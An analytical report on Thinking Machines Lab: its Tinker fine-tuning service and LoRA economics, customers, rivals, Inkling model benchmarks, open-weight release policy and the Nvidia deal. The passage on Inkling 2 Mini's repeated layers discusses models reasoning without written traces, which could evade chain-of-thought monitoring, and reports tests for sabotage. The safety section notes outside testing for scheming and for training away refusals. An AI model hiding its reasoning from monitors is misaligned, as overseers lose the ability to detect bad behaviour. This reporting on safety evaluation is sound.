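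Private prices usually move more slowly than public ones, however, and a venture firm whose limited partners have committed their money for ten years can ignore a bad month. Nvidia can also easily afford its part. It made $65.3 billion in profit in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and $2.5 billion is less than 4% of that. If Anthropic is a guide, demand for shares in AI developers has held up better than demand for chip shares. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of listing but had more than recovered by early December.

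The $40 billion figure in Business Insider's report probably predates the November 5 fall, since the report appeared the same day. If the investors have become more cautious since then and haven't signed, they could ask for a lower price. They could also keep the price and ask for more protection, as SpaceX's investors did in August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches. SpaceX promised them twice their money back if it was acquired. Its post-money valuation rose 36% from the previous round, while Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value fell 67%.

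## How Tinker works and what it earns

Tinker probably brings in nearly all of Thinking Machines' revenue, because the company gives away the weights of its own models. According to The Next Web, customers pay to use hardware that Thinking Machines runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the first customers as researchers who knew how to train models but didn't want the cost and trouble of managing their own chips. Large businesses came later and cared more about speed, security and running the finished models.

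### One job from start to finish

Suppose a bank wants a model that picks out the news its traders need to see. The bank has 10,000 old articles, each with an analyst's verdict. Each article and its verdict total about 2,000 tokens, which are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that language models read and write.

A programmer at the bank writes a short script and runs it on an ordinary computer. The script names an open-weight model, and Tinker loads that model onto graphics chips (GPUs) in a data center. The script then sends the articles in batches of, say, 100. It controls the work with four main calls, or requests to Tinker's machines:

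- `forward_backward` runs a batch through the model, measures how far its predictions are from the analysts' verdicts, and calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each trainable number to reduce the error. The model itself stays the same at this point.
- `optim_step` uses the gradient to change the trainable numbers slightly.
- `sample` makes the model write text, so the bank can test it on articles that were not in the training data.
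- `save_state` stores the trained numbers and the state of the training process, so the job can resume later.

The script calls `forward_backward` and then `optim_step`, repeating the pair 100 times to cover all the articles once, or 300 times for three passes. The bank can then download what it has trained and run the model wherever it likes.

Many customers use reinforcement learning instead, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* describes a loop that starts with `sample`, which generates answers to the customer's prompts on Tinker's machines. The customer's code scores the answers, and `forward_backward` and `optim_step` then make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model generates the next set of answers. Customers apply their expertise mostly in the scoring. Mantic, a forecasting company that has used Tinker since its launch,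 rewards a model for giving probabilities that match what later happened.

The customer therefore decides what the model learns and how, while Thinking Machines keeps the hardware working. If a GPU fails during a request, Tinker moves the work to another one, and the customer's script waits a little longer. Other fine-tuning services take an uploaded file and return a trained model, which is easier but gives the customer little control. Tinker's customers still have to send their data to somebody else's machines, though Thinking Machines promises never to train its own models on it.

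### Training a small adapter

Tinker can do this fairly cheaply because it changes very little of the model. A language model consists mostly of matrices, large tables of numbers called weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds a small correction. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives the formula:

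W′ = W + γBA

W′ is the adapted matrix, B and A are two thin matrices that the customer trains, and γ is a fixed scaling constant. Together, B and A form an adapter. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter doesn't change the model's behavior until training begins.

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Their product BA is the same size as W, so it can be added to W, but A and B together have only 131,072 entries, 1/128 as many as W. Because BA reduces each input of 4,096 numbers to 16 before expanding it back to 4,096, it can make fewer kinds of change than an arbitrary matrix of that size could, though a higher rank allows more.

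LoRA needs about 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning for this matrix. Full fine-tuning needs about 50.3 million for each token. A third are used to run the model, a third to trace the error back through it and a third to calculate how to change W. LoRA replaces the last third with a much smaller calculation for A and B, which reduces the total to about 33.9 million.

The memory savings are larger. Full fine-tuning has to store a gradient and running averages for every weight, often at higher precision than the weights. Full fine-tuning usually takes around ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

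Above all, LoRA lets customers share hardware. Since W never changes, many customers can use one copy of it, each with a separate adapter. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Scaling down the parameter counts in *LoRA Without Regret* gives about 44 million numbers for a rank-16 adapter for the whole model, which take up 88 megabytes. About 180 adapters fit in the space of one more copy of the model. With full fine-tuning, each customer would need a complete copy.

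Sharing GPUs also keeps them busy. A customer doing reinforcement learning often stops to score answers, and a GPU reserved for that customer would sit idle in the meantime. On shared machines, another customer's work can fill the gap. This is probably why Thinking Machines can charge by the token, while companies that rent out GPUs usually charge by the hour.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

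Adapters would be of little use if they learned much less than full models. Before Tinker launched, co-founder John Schulman, now chief scientist, and colleagues tested this in *LoRA Without Regret*. They trained Llama and Qwen models on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, using ranks from 1 to 512. For each rank they tried many learning rates, which set the size of each update, so that a poor setting wouldn't skew the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning.

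High-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same error. Low-rank adapters kept pace for a while and then learned more slowly, apparently because they had run out of capacity. LoRA also did worse with large batches, whatever the rank. It did worse, too, when the researchers applied it only to a model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text. Most earlier users had applied it only to those layers, following the original LoRA paper.

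For reinforcement learning on math problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab explains this by estimating how much information there is to learn. The score at the end of an answer provides roughly one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so there were at most 320,000 bits to learn, and the rank-1 adapter had 3 million numbers to store them in.

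The same reasoning suggests that LoRA would suit the bank. Its 10,000 articles contain 20 million tokens, and memorizing ordinary text takes about one bit per token, or about 20 million bits in all. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter, so a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B could hold about 88 million bits. That adapter would probably be too small to teach the model a new field from 10 billion tokens of specialist text, even though an adapter can learn from text without memorizing it.

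An outside test by Baseten (2025), which now sells a competing training service, supports the main result. Baseten used LoRA to train models to write up medical appointments. Models trained at ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while those at rank 8 and above kept up. The test was fairly demanding because Baseten's examples were about three times as long as the bank's.

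The evidence is weaker for the jobs that bring in the most money per token. The company's reinforcement learning experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and problems with a single correct answer. Tinker now offers models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, and customers train them on much vaguer tasks, such as legal and consulting work. LoRA may work just as well there, and some customers' results suggest that it works well enough, but those customers didn't compare it with full fine-tuning.

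### What a job costs

Tinker charges separately for reading a prompt, writing an answer and training. The table lists mid-November 2026 prices from Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*, in dollars per million tokens. The last two columns give the cost of the bank's job (three passes over 20 million tokens) and the number of training tokens that would bring in $100 million a year.

| Model | Developer | Reading | Writing | Training | Bank's job (60 million tokens) | Training tokens for $100 million |
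|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | $0.195 | $0.60 | $0.44 | $26 | 227 trillion |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | $0.33 | $0.84 | $0.737 | $44 | 136 trillion |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | $0.30 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $90 | 67 trillion |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | $1.87 | $4.68 | $5.61 | $337 | 18 trillion |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 | $1,920 | 3.1 trillion |

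At $90 a job, Thinking Machines would need 1.1 million jobs like the bank's to earn $100 million, or about 3,000 a day. Those jobs would use 67 trillion tokens, about 1.5 times the 45 trillion on which the company first trained Inkling, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). To earn $300 million, it would need 9,000 jobs a day. It's hard to believe that so many businesses are fine-tuning models, so most of the revenue probably comes from much bigger jobs.

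Reinforcement learning can easily produce them, because the customer pays both for the model to write its answers and for training on them. A job with 10,000 problems and 32 answers each, as in the company's math experiment, costs about $850 on Inkling 2 Small if each answer is 1,000 tokens and each prompt is 100. If the model is an agent that works through a long task and writes 50,000 tokens each time, the cost rises to about $40,000. The same agent job would cost more than $900,000 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, and about 110 such jobs would bring in $100 million.

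A few dozen heavy users could account for most of Tinker's sales. Twenty-five customers spending $1 million a month would bring in $300 million a year. These customers could leave or finish a project at any time.

智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese technology news article on the release of Inkling 2 Small, describes a smaller real job. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines, the model fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and fixed its own mistakes. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and cut the Alibaba model's prediction error on new data by about 15%. If models can do this work reliably, businesses without specialists could become customers, which would help Tinker more than a lower price per token.

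*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reported that the price of training Qwen3-8B would rise from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens in July. In October, Thinking Machines announced price cuts, which it attributed to more efficient operation. The company says it prices models like Inkling, which use only some of their parameters for each token, by the number they use. Inkling 2 Small uses 17 billion parameters per token and the older Inkling-Small uses 12 billion, so the newer model should cost more, but training it costs 13% less. The company may have found a cheaper way to run the new model, or it may be accepting a lower profit to attract users.

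Huynh also estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting GPUs directly to train a small model. If Thinking Machines paid ordinary rental prices and used its chips at full capacity, it would keep 50% to 75% of its revenue from such jobs after paying for the hardware. Huynh's article appeared on the blog of Beam, a company that rents out GPUs and has an incentive to make Tinker look expensive. Huynh finds Tinker cheap for short experiments and for large models, so the profit on those jobs is probably smaller. Thinking Machines has published no figures on its costs.

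### The two revenue reports

The Information reported annualized revenue of "at least a few hundred million dollars", according to PYMNTS. The Next Web attributes the figure to Stephanie Palazzolo, one of the reporters on the story. TechCrunch's source said only "more than $100 million".

Both reports can be right. A cautious source might give a round number that the company had clearly passed. The sources may also have been describing different months. A business growing 25% a month triples in about five months, so a figure from the spring could be a third of one from August. Or they may have counted different things, since annualized revenue has no standard definition. Some companies include signed contracts that customers haven't yet paid for, and others multiply revenue from their best recent week by 52.

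No auditor has checked either figure, and Thinking Machines has not published its own. The Information's figure is more specific and therefore somewhat more useful, but someone who wants the funding round to succeed would prefer the higher number.

Even if the higher figure of $300 million in annualized revenue is right, the company has probably not yet earned that much. That rate is about $25 million a month. If monthly revenue rose steadily from zero in December 2025, when Tinker opened to everyone, to $25 million in August 2026, the total for those nine months would be a little over $110 million.

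### Who uses Tinker

Thinking Machines lists more than a dozen users on its website but doesn't say how much they pay. The best known is Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge funds. It trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to find relevant financial news, signs of interest-rate changes and useful analysis in long documents. On six such tasks, the trained model was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cost about one-fourteenth as much to run.

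Several other customers also mainly wanted lower costs or faster answers. Glean, which makes search software for businesses, trained a small Nvidia model to look for information inside a company. It reported that its full system took about half as long to answer, with comparable quality. Chroma, a database company, trained a small OpenAI model to search through documents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly better at finding the right material but cost about 20 times as much per query.

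Mercor, which sells training tasks to AI labs, used Tinker to check that its tasks teach models something. It trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 1,240 tasks from banking, law and consulting, and the number of new tasks the model fully solved rose from 55 to 110 out of 480. This kind of customer may be especially valuable because it has to train models repeatedly to test what it sells, but it also depends on the big labs continuing to buy its tasks.

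These results come from the customers or from Thinking Machines, which publishes successes on its website and would leave out customers who got no useful results from Tinker. Some also come with little supporting detail. Krea, a maker of image tools, reported that its trained model matched one of Google's in 90% of cases at a tenth of the cost, but gave no details of the test.

Still, they make a reasonable case that fine-tuning is worth paying for when a business has a narrow task, a clear way to score the answers and enough volume for running costs to matter. The advantage may not last, because a new general model could easily beat Bridgewater's by more than six percentage points, and Bridgewater would then have to retrain its model or switch to the new one.

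Almost all the published examples name the model the customer started with. These models came from OpenAI, Nvidia and Chinese companies, and none was Inkling. Many of the projects probably began before Inkling came out in July 2026, but Krea used Qwen3.8, one of the newer models on Tinker. So Tinker's business doesn't seem to depend on the company's own models yet, and an investor could reasonably ask how much the expensive work of training them adds to sales.

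### Why a customer might leave

Not much stops a customer from doing the same work elsewhere. The models on Tinker have open weights, so anyone can download them, and customers can also download their adapters. Thinking Machines published its research on LoRA, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce the results with a free software library. *RL Learning with LoRA*, by the pseudonymous developer kalomaze, describes adding LoRA to another free library, prime-rl.

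A business that doesn't want to manage GPUs has alternatives to Tinker. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* promises almost exactly what Tinker does: "You write the training loop. Together runs the hard infrastructure." The main calls in Baseten's Loops service have the same names as Tinker's, including `forward_backward`, `optim_step` and `save_state`, so a customer could probably move a script from one to the other with few changes. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* shows how to point code written for Tinker at a different server. The startup Applied Compute serves businesses that would rather not write any training code.

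These rivals have copied Tinker's design and made it close to a standard. That helps Thinking Machines find customers, since programmers who learn the method elsewhere can use Tinker immediately, but it also makes it easy for customers to switch to a rival. Together AI may have an advantage for the largest jobs, because its *API Reference* lists full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. In October 2025 Thinking Machines Lab said it expected to add full fine-tuning, but a year later its price list still covered only LoRA.

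The company mostly argues that it runs the service better. It says Tinker can handle tens of thousands of requests at once, shifts GPUs between models as demand changes, and has moved to newer chips twice without interrupting anyone's work. For large businesses, it has added access controls, a log of who did what, and private network connections. It also publishes recipes, which are ready-made code for jobs such as training a search agent or a forecaster. All of this is useful, and a bank whose security department has approved Tinker may not want to repeat the process with another provider. But well-funded rivals can build the same things, and some already have more experience running models for big customers.

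An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, and Thinking Machines regularly removes older models from Tinker, so customers also sometimes have reason to reconsider using the service. In June 2026 the company retired its version of Qwen3-235B, apparently the one Bridgewater had used. A customer in that position can train a new adapter on a newer model, which brings Tinker more revenue, or take the old adapter and run it elsewhere.

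Running the finished model could earn Thinking Machines much more than training it. If the bank's model handled a million articles a month, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 500 for each, the bank would pay $1,100 a month at Tinker's prices for Inkling 2 Small, compared with a single payment of $90 for training. Thinking Machines has started a service for running models at this scale, but in mid-November it was still in beta, covered only the Inkling family, and had a waitlist for production use.

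Competitors can run the same models because the weights are free. Four days after the company released the weights of Inkling 2 Small, five other companies were selling access to it, according to the comparison site ModelIndex.ai's *Inkling 2 Small API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Four of them, including Together AI and Modal, charged the same as Thinking Machines for reading and writing. The fifth, PrimeIntellect, charged half as much, so using the unmodified model there for the bank's million articles would cost $550 a month.

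## What the company's own models can do

Much of the $40 billion price depends on whether Thinking Machines can become a major developer of its own models. It has released four so far, all in the second half of 2026.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Operations per token | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | July 15 | 975 billion | 41 billion | 82 billion | Text, images, audio |
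| Inkling-Small | July 30 | 276 billion | 12 billion | 24 billion | Text, images, audio |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 594 billion | 17 billion | 34 billion | Text, images |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 20 | 26.4 billion | 5.4 billion, counting repeated use | 10.8 billion | Text, images |

### Why active parameters matter

All four are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. An ordinary "dense" language model uses all its weights for every token.

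Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes Inkling, a model with 66 layers. In nearly all of them, a small network called a router scores 256 experts for the current token and sends the token to the six with the highest scores. Two more experts handle every token. The layer combines the eight outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The next token may go to six different experts. Other parts of the model also run for every token. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who examined the published code, calculates that about 4.2% of the weights are active for any one token.

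Running cost depends mainly on the active weights, because each one takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) uses this rule to estimate the computing needed for an answer:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

Inkling needs about 82 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need 1,950 billion, almost 24 times as many. A small model can need more operations per answer than a large one if its answers are much longer.

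The savings don't extend to memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token and the chips have to hold all of them. At full precision Inkling needs about 2 terabytes of memory, or eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and a compressed version needs four. Anyone can download Inkling for free, but a business with a few users would leave those chips idle most of the time, so most people who want to use it will have to pay somebody to run it.

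### The first generation

Thinking Machines Lab describes Inkling as its first major training effort. Training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as running it, so the initial training on 45 trillion tokens took roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At a quadrillion useful operations per second each, 5,000 chips would finish in about 26 days. That estimate excludes failed experiments and later training.

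The company then had Inkling imitate examples written by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This took a small fraction of the computing. Most of the later training was reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Inkling's reasoning results improved "log-linearly", meaning that each doubling of this training brought the same gain. It is encouraging that the method was still working when the company stopped, but each further gain of the same size takes twice as much training as the last.

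The company's published results support its admission that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today". In the table, Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult academic questions, SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests whether they can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. IFBench tests whether models follow detailed instructions, and SimpleQA Verified consists of short factual questions. The Inkling-Small results come from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

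| Test | Inkling | Inkling-Small | GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open weights) | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.7% | 31.6% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 47.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 82.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8% | 64.7% | 82.7% | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| IFBench | 79.8% | 82.2% | 73.3% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 43.9% | 20.6% | 38.1% | 68.3% | 71.6% |

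Thinking Machines ran Inkling at nearly its highest effort setting and let it use up to 256,000 tokens on each coding task. Many of the competitors' scores came from their own developers, who used different setups, and this can change results a lot. On Terminal-Bench, the company measured Inkling inside its own coding software, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) got only 55% for both Inkling and Inkling-Small. Raschka warns that small gaps between such results are hard to interpret. The 19-point gap between Inkling and GLM-5.2 on the same test is harder to attribute to differences in setup.

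Inkling did better at forecasting, which some Tinker customers care about. Without web search, it tied Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on ForecastBench and scored slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though the company tested a different version of Inkling from the one it released.

Inkling-Small is better evidence that the team is improving. It came out two weeks after Inkling and matched or beat it on most reasoning and coding tests with 28% of the parameters. The company began training it later, with better data and methods, and used Inkling as a teacher model for part of the training. But its SimpleQA score shows that it stores far fewer facts. How many facts a model stores depends mostly on its total parameter count, so better training can't easily make up for a smaller size.

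### Inkling 2 Small

In November the company released Inkling 2 Small, a bigger improvement. It trained the model on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). For many of these tasks, another AI model judged its approach as well as whether its code worked. The company also tested early versions with programmers through the coding tool OpenCode, under the name Fledge-Alpha.

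*Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the model scored 31 on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several difficult tests. The older Inkling-Small scored 18 points lower on the same version. Its July score of 40 came from an earlier version of the index with easier tests, so it isn't comparable with the new model's 31.

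The largest gains were on tasks that take many steps. Inkling 2 Small scored 46% on a test of automating office work and 25% on the programming test FrontierCode 2.0, while Inkling-Small scored 5% on both. The new model also guesses less. On a test of factual knowledge, Inkling-Small tried to answer 77% of the questions and got 32% right. Inkling 2 Small tried 53% and got 34% right, so it was much better at skipping questions it would have gotten wrong.

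These gains took a lot more computing. Inkling 2 Small generates about 150,000 tokens per task in the index, compared with 37,000 for Inkling-Small. It also has more active parameters, so by the formula above, generating its answers takes 5.7 times as many operations. Some of the 18 points probably come from the extra work on each task, but it's impossible to tell how many from this comparison.

The cost per task rose almost sixfold, from $0.20 to $1.18. Writing 150,000 tokens costs $0.15 at Thinking Machines' prices, so most of the cost apparently comes from reading, because an agent has to reread instructions, files and its earlier work at every step.

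Inkling 2 Small is still much cheaper than some closed models that do about as well. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the same index score at its high setting and costs $7.77 per task, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $10.02 at its medium setting. But OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna scores 28 and costs $0.15, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). Luna scores three points lower than Inkling 2 Small at about an eighth of the price. That weakens the case for Inkling 2 Small as an inexpensive general model, although customers can't download Luna and retrain it however they like.

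The new model also doesn't accept audio, as the old one did, even though the company designed Inkling partly to work behind a system that talks with people in real time. It also divides text into tokens differently. *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, found that the same Korean text takes about 31% more tokens than with Inkling-Small. Training costs 13% less per token, but training on that text still costs about 14% more.

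### Compared with the best models

When Inkling 2 Small came out, Artificial Analysis wrote that it would have the highest score of any open-weight model from outside China once the company released the weights. In the company's own coding results, it beat Meta's Muse Spark Open on all five tests with scores for both models. Its results against Chinese open-weight models were mixed.

| Test | Inkling 2 Small | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi K3 |
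|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 25.4% | 28.5% | 14.2% | 17.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 72.1% | 77.0% | 63.4% | 68.5% |
| Vibe Code Bench 1.1 | 81.6% | 87.7% | 30.8% | 85.0% |
| PostTrainBench 1.2 | 31.9% | 30.5% | 36.8% | 31.5% |
| Terminal Bench Science 0.1 | 5.7% | 12.9% | 4.8% | 8.1% |

DeepSeek's model won four of these five comparisons. Developers usually use the name "Flash" for their faster, cheaper models. According to the Korean post, Inkling 2 Small also trailed both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash on two more tests, which appear in the model card but not in the launch announcement. It scored 13.1% on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

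The table leaves out Moonshot AI's stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the company included it and some of the best closed models in a test of writing fast programs for GPUs. Each model had four attempts at 69 tasks, with a limit of ten hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 on average, Kimi K3.1 Pro 60.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 60. Inkling 2 Small solved 54.25, about one fewer than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

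That is a respectable result for a company that has been releasing models for only four months, but the best closed models have since improved. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Google's Gemini 4 models led the Intelligence Index. Thinking Machines is now competing with the big labs' cheaper models and the better Chinese open-weight ones. The name Inkling 2 Small suggests that a larger second-generation model is coming, and Axios reported in July that the company was already training more powerful successors. For now, investors can see that the company's models are improving quickly, but none of them leads the industry.

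### A small model that reuses its layers

With its newest model, Inkling 2 Mini, the company tried to get better results by changing the design. The model has 24 layers, and each token passes through the middle 12 three times, which allows more computation with the same weights. Each token uses about 5.4 billion parameters counting repeats, but only a little over 3 billion distinct ones. The model takes up about 20 gigabytes, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes researchers using it offline on a laptop during a flight to build a simple flight simulator.

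Artificial Analysis gives Mini a score of 20 on the Intelligence Index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. Mini costs $0.59 per task, about a sixth as much as the Alibaba model, and takes 9 minutes instead of 38. Mini still costs almost four times as much as GPT-6 Luna, which scores eight points higher, so its main attraction is that it can run on a customer's own computer. The extra passes improve reasoning but don't let the model store more facts, so Mini depends on search for many questions.

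Repeated layers could also make a model harder to supervise. Developers often look for bad behavior in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and a model that can think more between words may need to write less. The company tested this with a research version that can use different numbers of passes through those layers. With one pass and no written reasoning, it could solve problems that take a person about 16 seconds. With three passes, that rose to about 37 seconds. When the model used more passes, its written reasoning became shorter but stayed readable, and the model didn't become more likely to sabotage tasks. The results are reassuring for a model this weak, but a much stronger one with the same design might be able to do far more without written reasoning.

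### Why give the weights away

Thinking Machines publishes its models under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights* describes the free weights as a way to attract developers, some of whom will later pay for training and hosting. It warns that this works only if the company builds up those paid services before open weights become a commodity.

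The company also gives up less than it seems to by releasing its model's weights, because businesses can already download DeepSeek's models and it would be hard to charge much for a closed model that does slightly worse. An American model with open weights has fewer competitors, and some businesses and governments would rather not depend on a Chinese one. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to answer questions on subjects that governments often censor, and says that it did well when Cognition, an outside company, tested this.

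Open models have helped Thinking Machines too. Besides the examples from Kimi K2.5, it took much of its mixture-of-experts design from DeepSeek-V3.

Thinking Machines Lab's stated reasons for openness are mostly about power. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* adds to the company's founding complaint about the power of a few labs, arguing that people can inspect and change a model's built-in assumptions only if they have its weights. Openness probably also helps the company recruit researchers who want others to see their work.

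However, other companies can sell the same model for less, as PrimeIntellect has done with Inkling 2 Small. Rivals can also study the model's design and train their own models on its answers. Thinking Machines can't undo the release by deleting the original, because somebody has already posted a full copy, *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*.

These costs will grow if the models improve. If Thinking Machines spent billions of dollars on a model better than its competitors' closed ones, it would lose a great deal by giving the model away, and its new investors might well object. Its release policy allows it to keep such a model closed for safety reasons, so the public might struggle to tell whether it had acted out of caution or to protect its profits.

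### The release policy

The company published that policy on July 31, the day after it released the weights of Inkling-Small. In it, the company argues that whether a release is safe depends on both the model and how well society can defend against misuse. Criminals could use a model that finds software flaws to break into computers, but if the software's maintainers get the model first, they can fix the flaws.

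The company therefore wants to widen access in stages. Trusted defenders could use a model first, then vetted researchers, then the public, while the company watched for misuse. Customers could also fine-tune a model on Tinker while the company kept the weights. They would get most of the benefits of an open model, and the company could still cut off anyone who misused it. Publishing the weights would be the last stage, though not every model would have to reach it. At each stage the company intends to choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

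The company has not decided how much evidence is enough. It says it still has to work out what should allow a model to move to the next stage, what should stop a release and how to measure society's readiness. It has promised a more detailed framework.

The company first put the policy to real use with Inkling 2 Small. On November 5 it made the model available only through Tinker and said it planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety tests. It released them later that autumn.

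The company's decision to wait is a good sign, but it was a weak test of its willingness to hold a model back. The company gave a target date before the outside testers had finished, so it evidently expected the model to pass. A short delay also did it little harm, and no competitor could sell the model in the meantime. Inkling 2 Mini, a weaker model, had open weights from launch.

### Safety results

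Before releasing its first generation of models, Thinking Machines tested whether they could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks, and how they responded to harmful requests in 17 languages. Four outside organizations also tested the models. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. According to the company, none of the four found that the models would add meaningfully to the risks from existing open-weight models.

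The company also published results from FORTRESS, a test of whether models refuse requests related to weapons and violence. Inkling scored 78.0% on the harmful requests, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for Claude Fable 5. It answered 95.9% of similar but harmless questions, while Claude Fable 5 answered 55.1%. The company described Inkling's safeguards as the strongest of any open-weight model in its comparison. Its results for Inkling-Small, published two weeks later, included another open-weight model, MiniMax M2.7, which scored higher than Inkling at 86.3%. Inkling-Small scored 71.6%.

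Anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can train away its refusals, so the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. These versions did no better than existing open-weight models. This is the most relevant safety result, but the company gave only its conclusion, without the scores others would need to check it.

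The standard is also fairly loose. A model passes if it adds little to the risk from models that people can already download, so the limit rises whenever another developer releases a more dangerous one. That was a reasonable way to judge Inkling, which was well behind the best models. It will be less useful if the new money lets Thinking Machines build the best open model, because there will be nothing comparable to measure it against.

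### Thin documentation

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who reviews new AI models on a blog, liked Inkling's license and welcomed another American open-weight model. But Willison found Inkling's model card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs" and the document on its training data almost empty. That document mainly says that the data came from the public internet and third parties, and that some of it may be subject to intellectual property rights.

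The AI Accountability Lab (2026), a research group in Dublin, gave the company's public summary of Inkling's training data a C+ for both transparency and usefulness. The summary followed the expected template but was often too general. The section on data collected from websites scored lowest, with about 40% for usefulness.

Thinking Machines has been more open about its methods. It has published the model's design, its main training techniques and long tables of results, including many in which competitors do better. Raschka still wants experiments that remove the design's unusual features one at a time to show which ones help. The missing information about training data is probably a bigger problem for businesses planning to build products on Inkling, because they can't easily judge the risk of a copyright claim or check whether the test questions were in that data.

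## Nvidia's double role and what the money would buy

To catch up with the best labs, Thinking Machines would need far more computing power than it used for Inkling. It plans to get much of it from Nvidia's newest machines, and Nvidia may supply half the money to pay for them.

### The March 2026 partnership

Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab announced the gigawatt agreement on March 10, 2026, alongside Nvidia's investment. The multiyear agreement covers Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's latest generation of AI hardware. Thinking Machines Lab said the companies would also work together on systems for training and running models on Nvidia's chips.

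It isn't clear how binding the arrangement is. In their announcement, the companies used the word "deploy", which could mean buying or renting machines. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines had "committed to use" the computing, while SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026) reported that the startup would buy billions of dollars of hardware. A firm order for a gigawatt could leave a startup owing tens of billions of dollars, but it could cut back a looser plan if money ran short.

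### What a gigawatt is and what it costs

A gigawatt is a billion watts of power. AI companies often describe large data centers by the power they use, since power limits how many chips a data center can run. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) compares a gigawatt to the needs of 750,000 homes.

Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* that Young Liu, chairman of the AI server assembler Foxconn, put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center built around Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware at up to $47 billion. It would hold about 3,557 racks, which are cabinets of connected chips, at $9.1 million each, or about $32.4 billion in total. The remaining $14.6 billion would cover the building, power supply, cooling and everything else.

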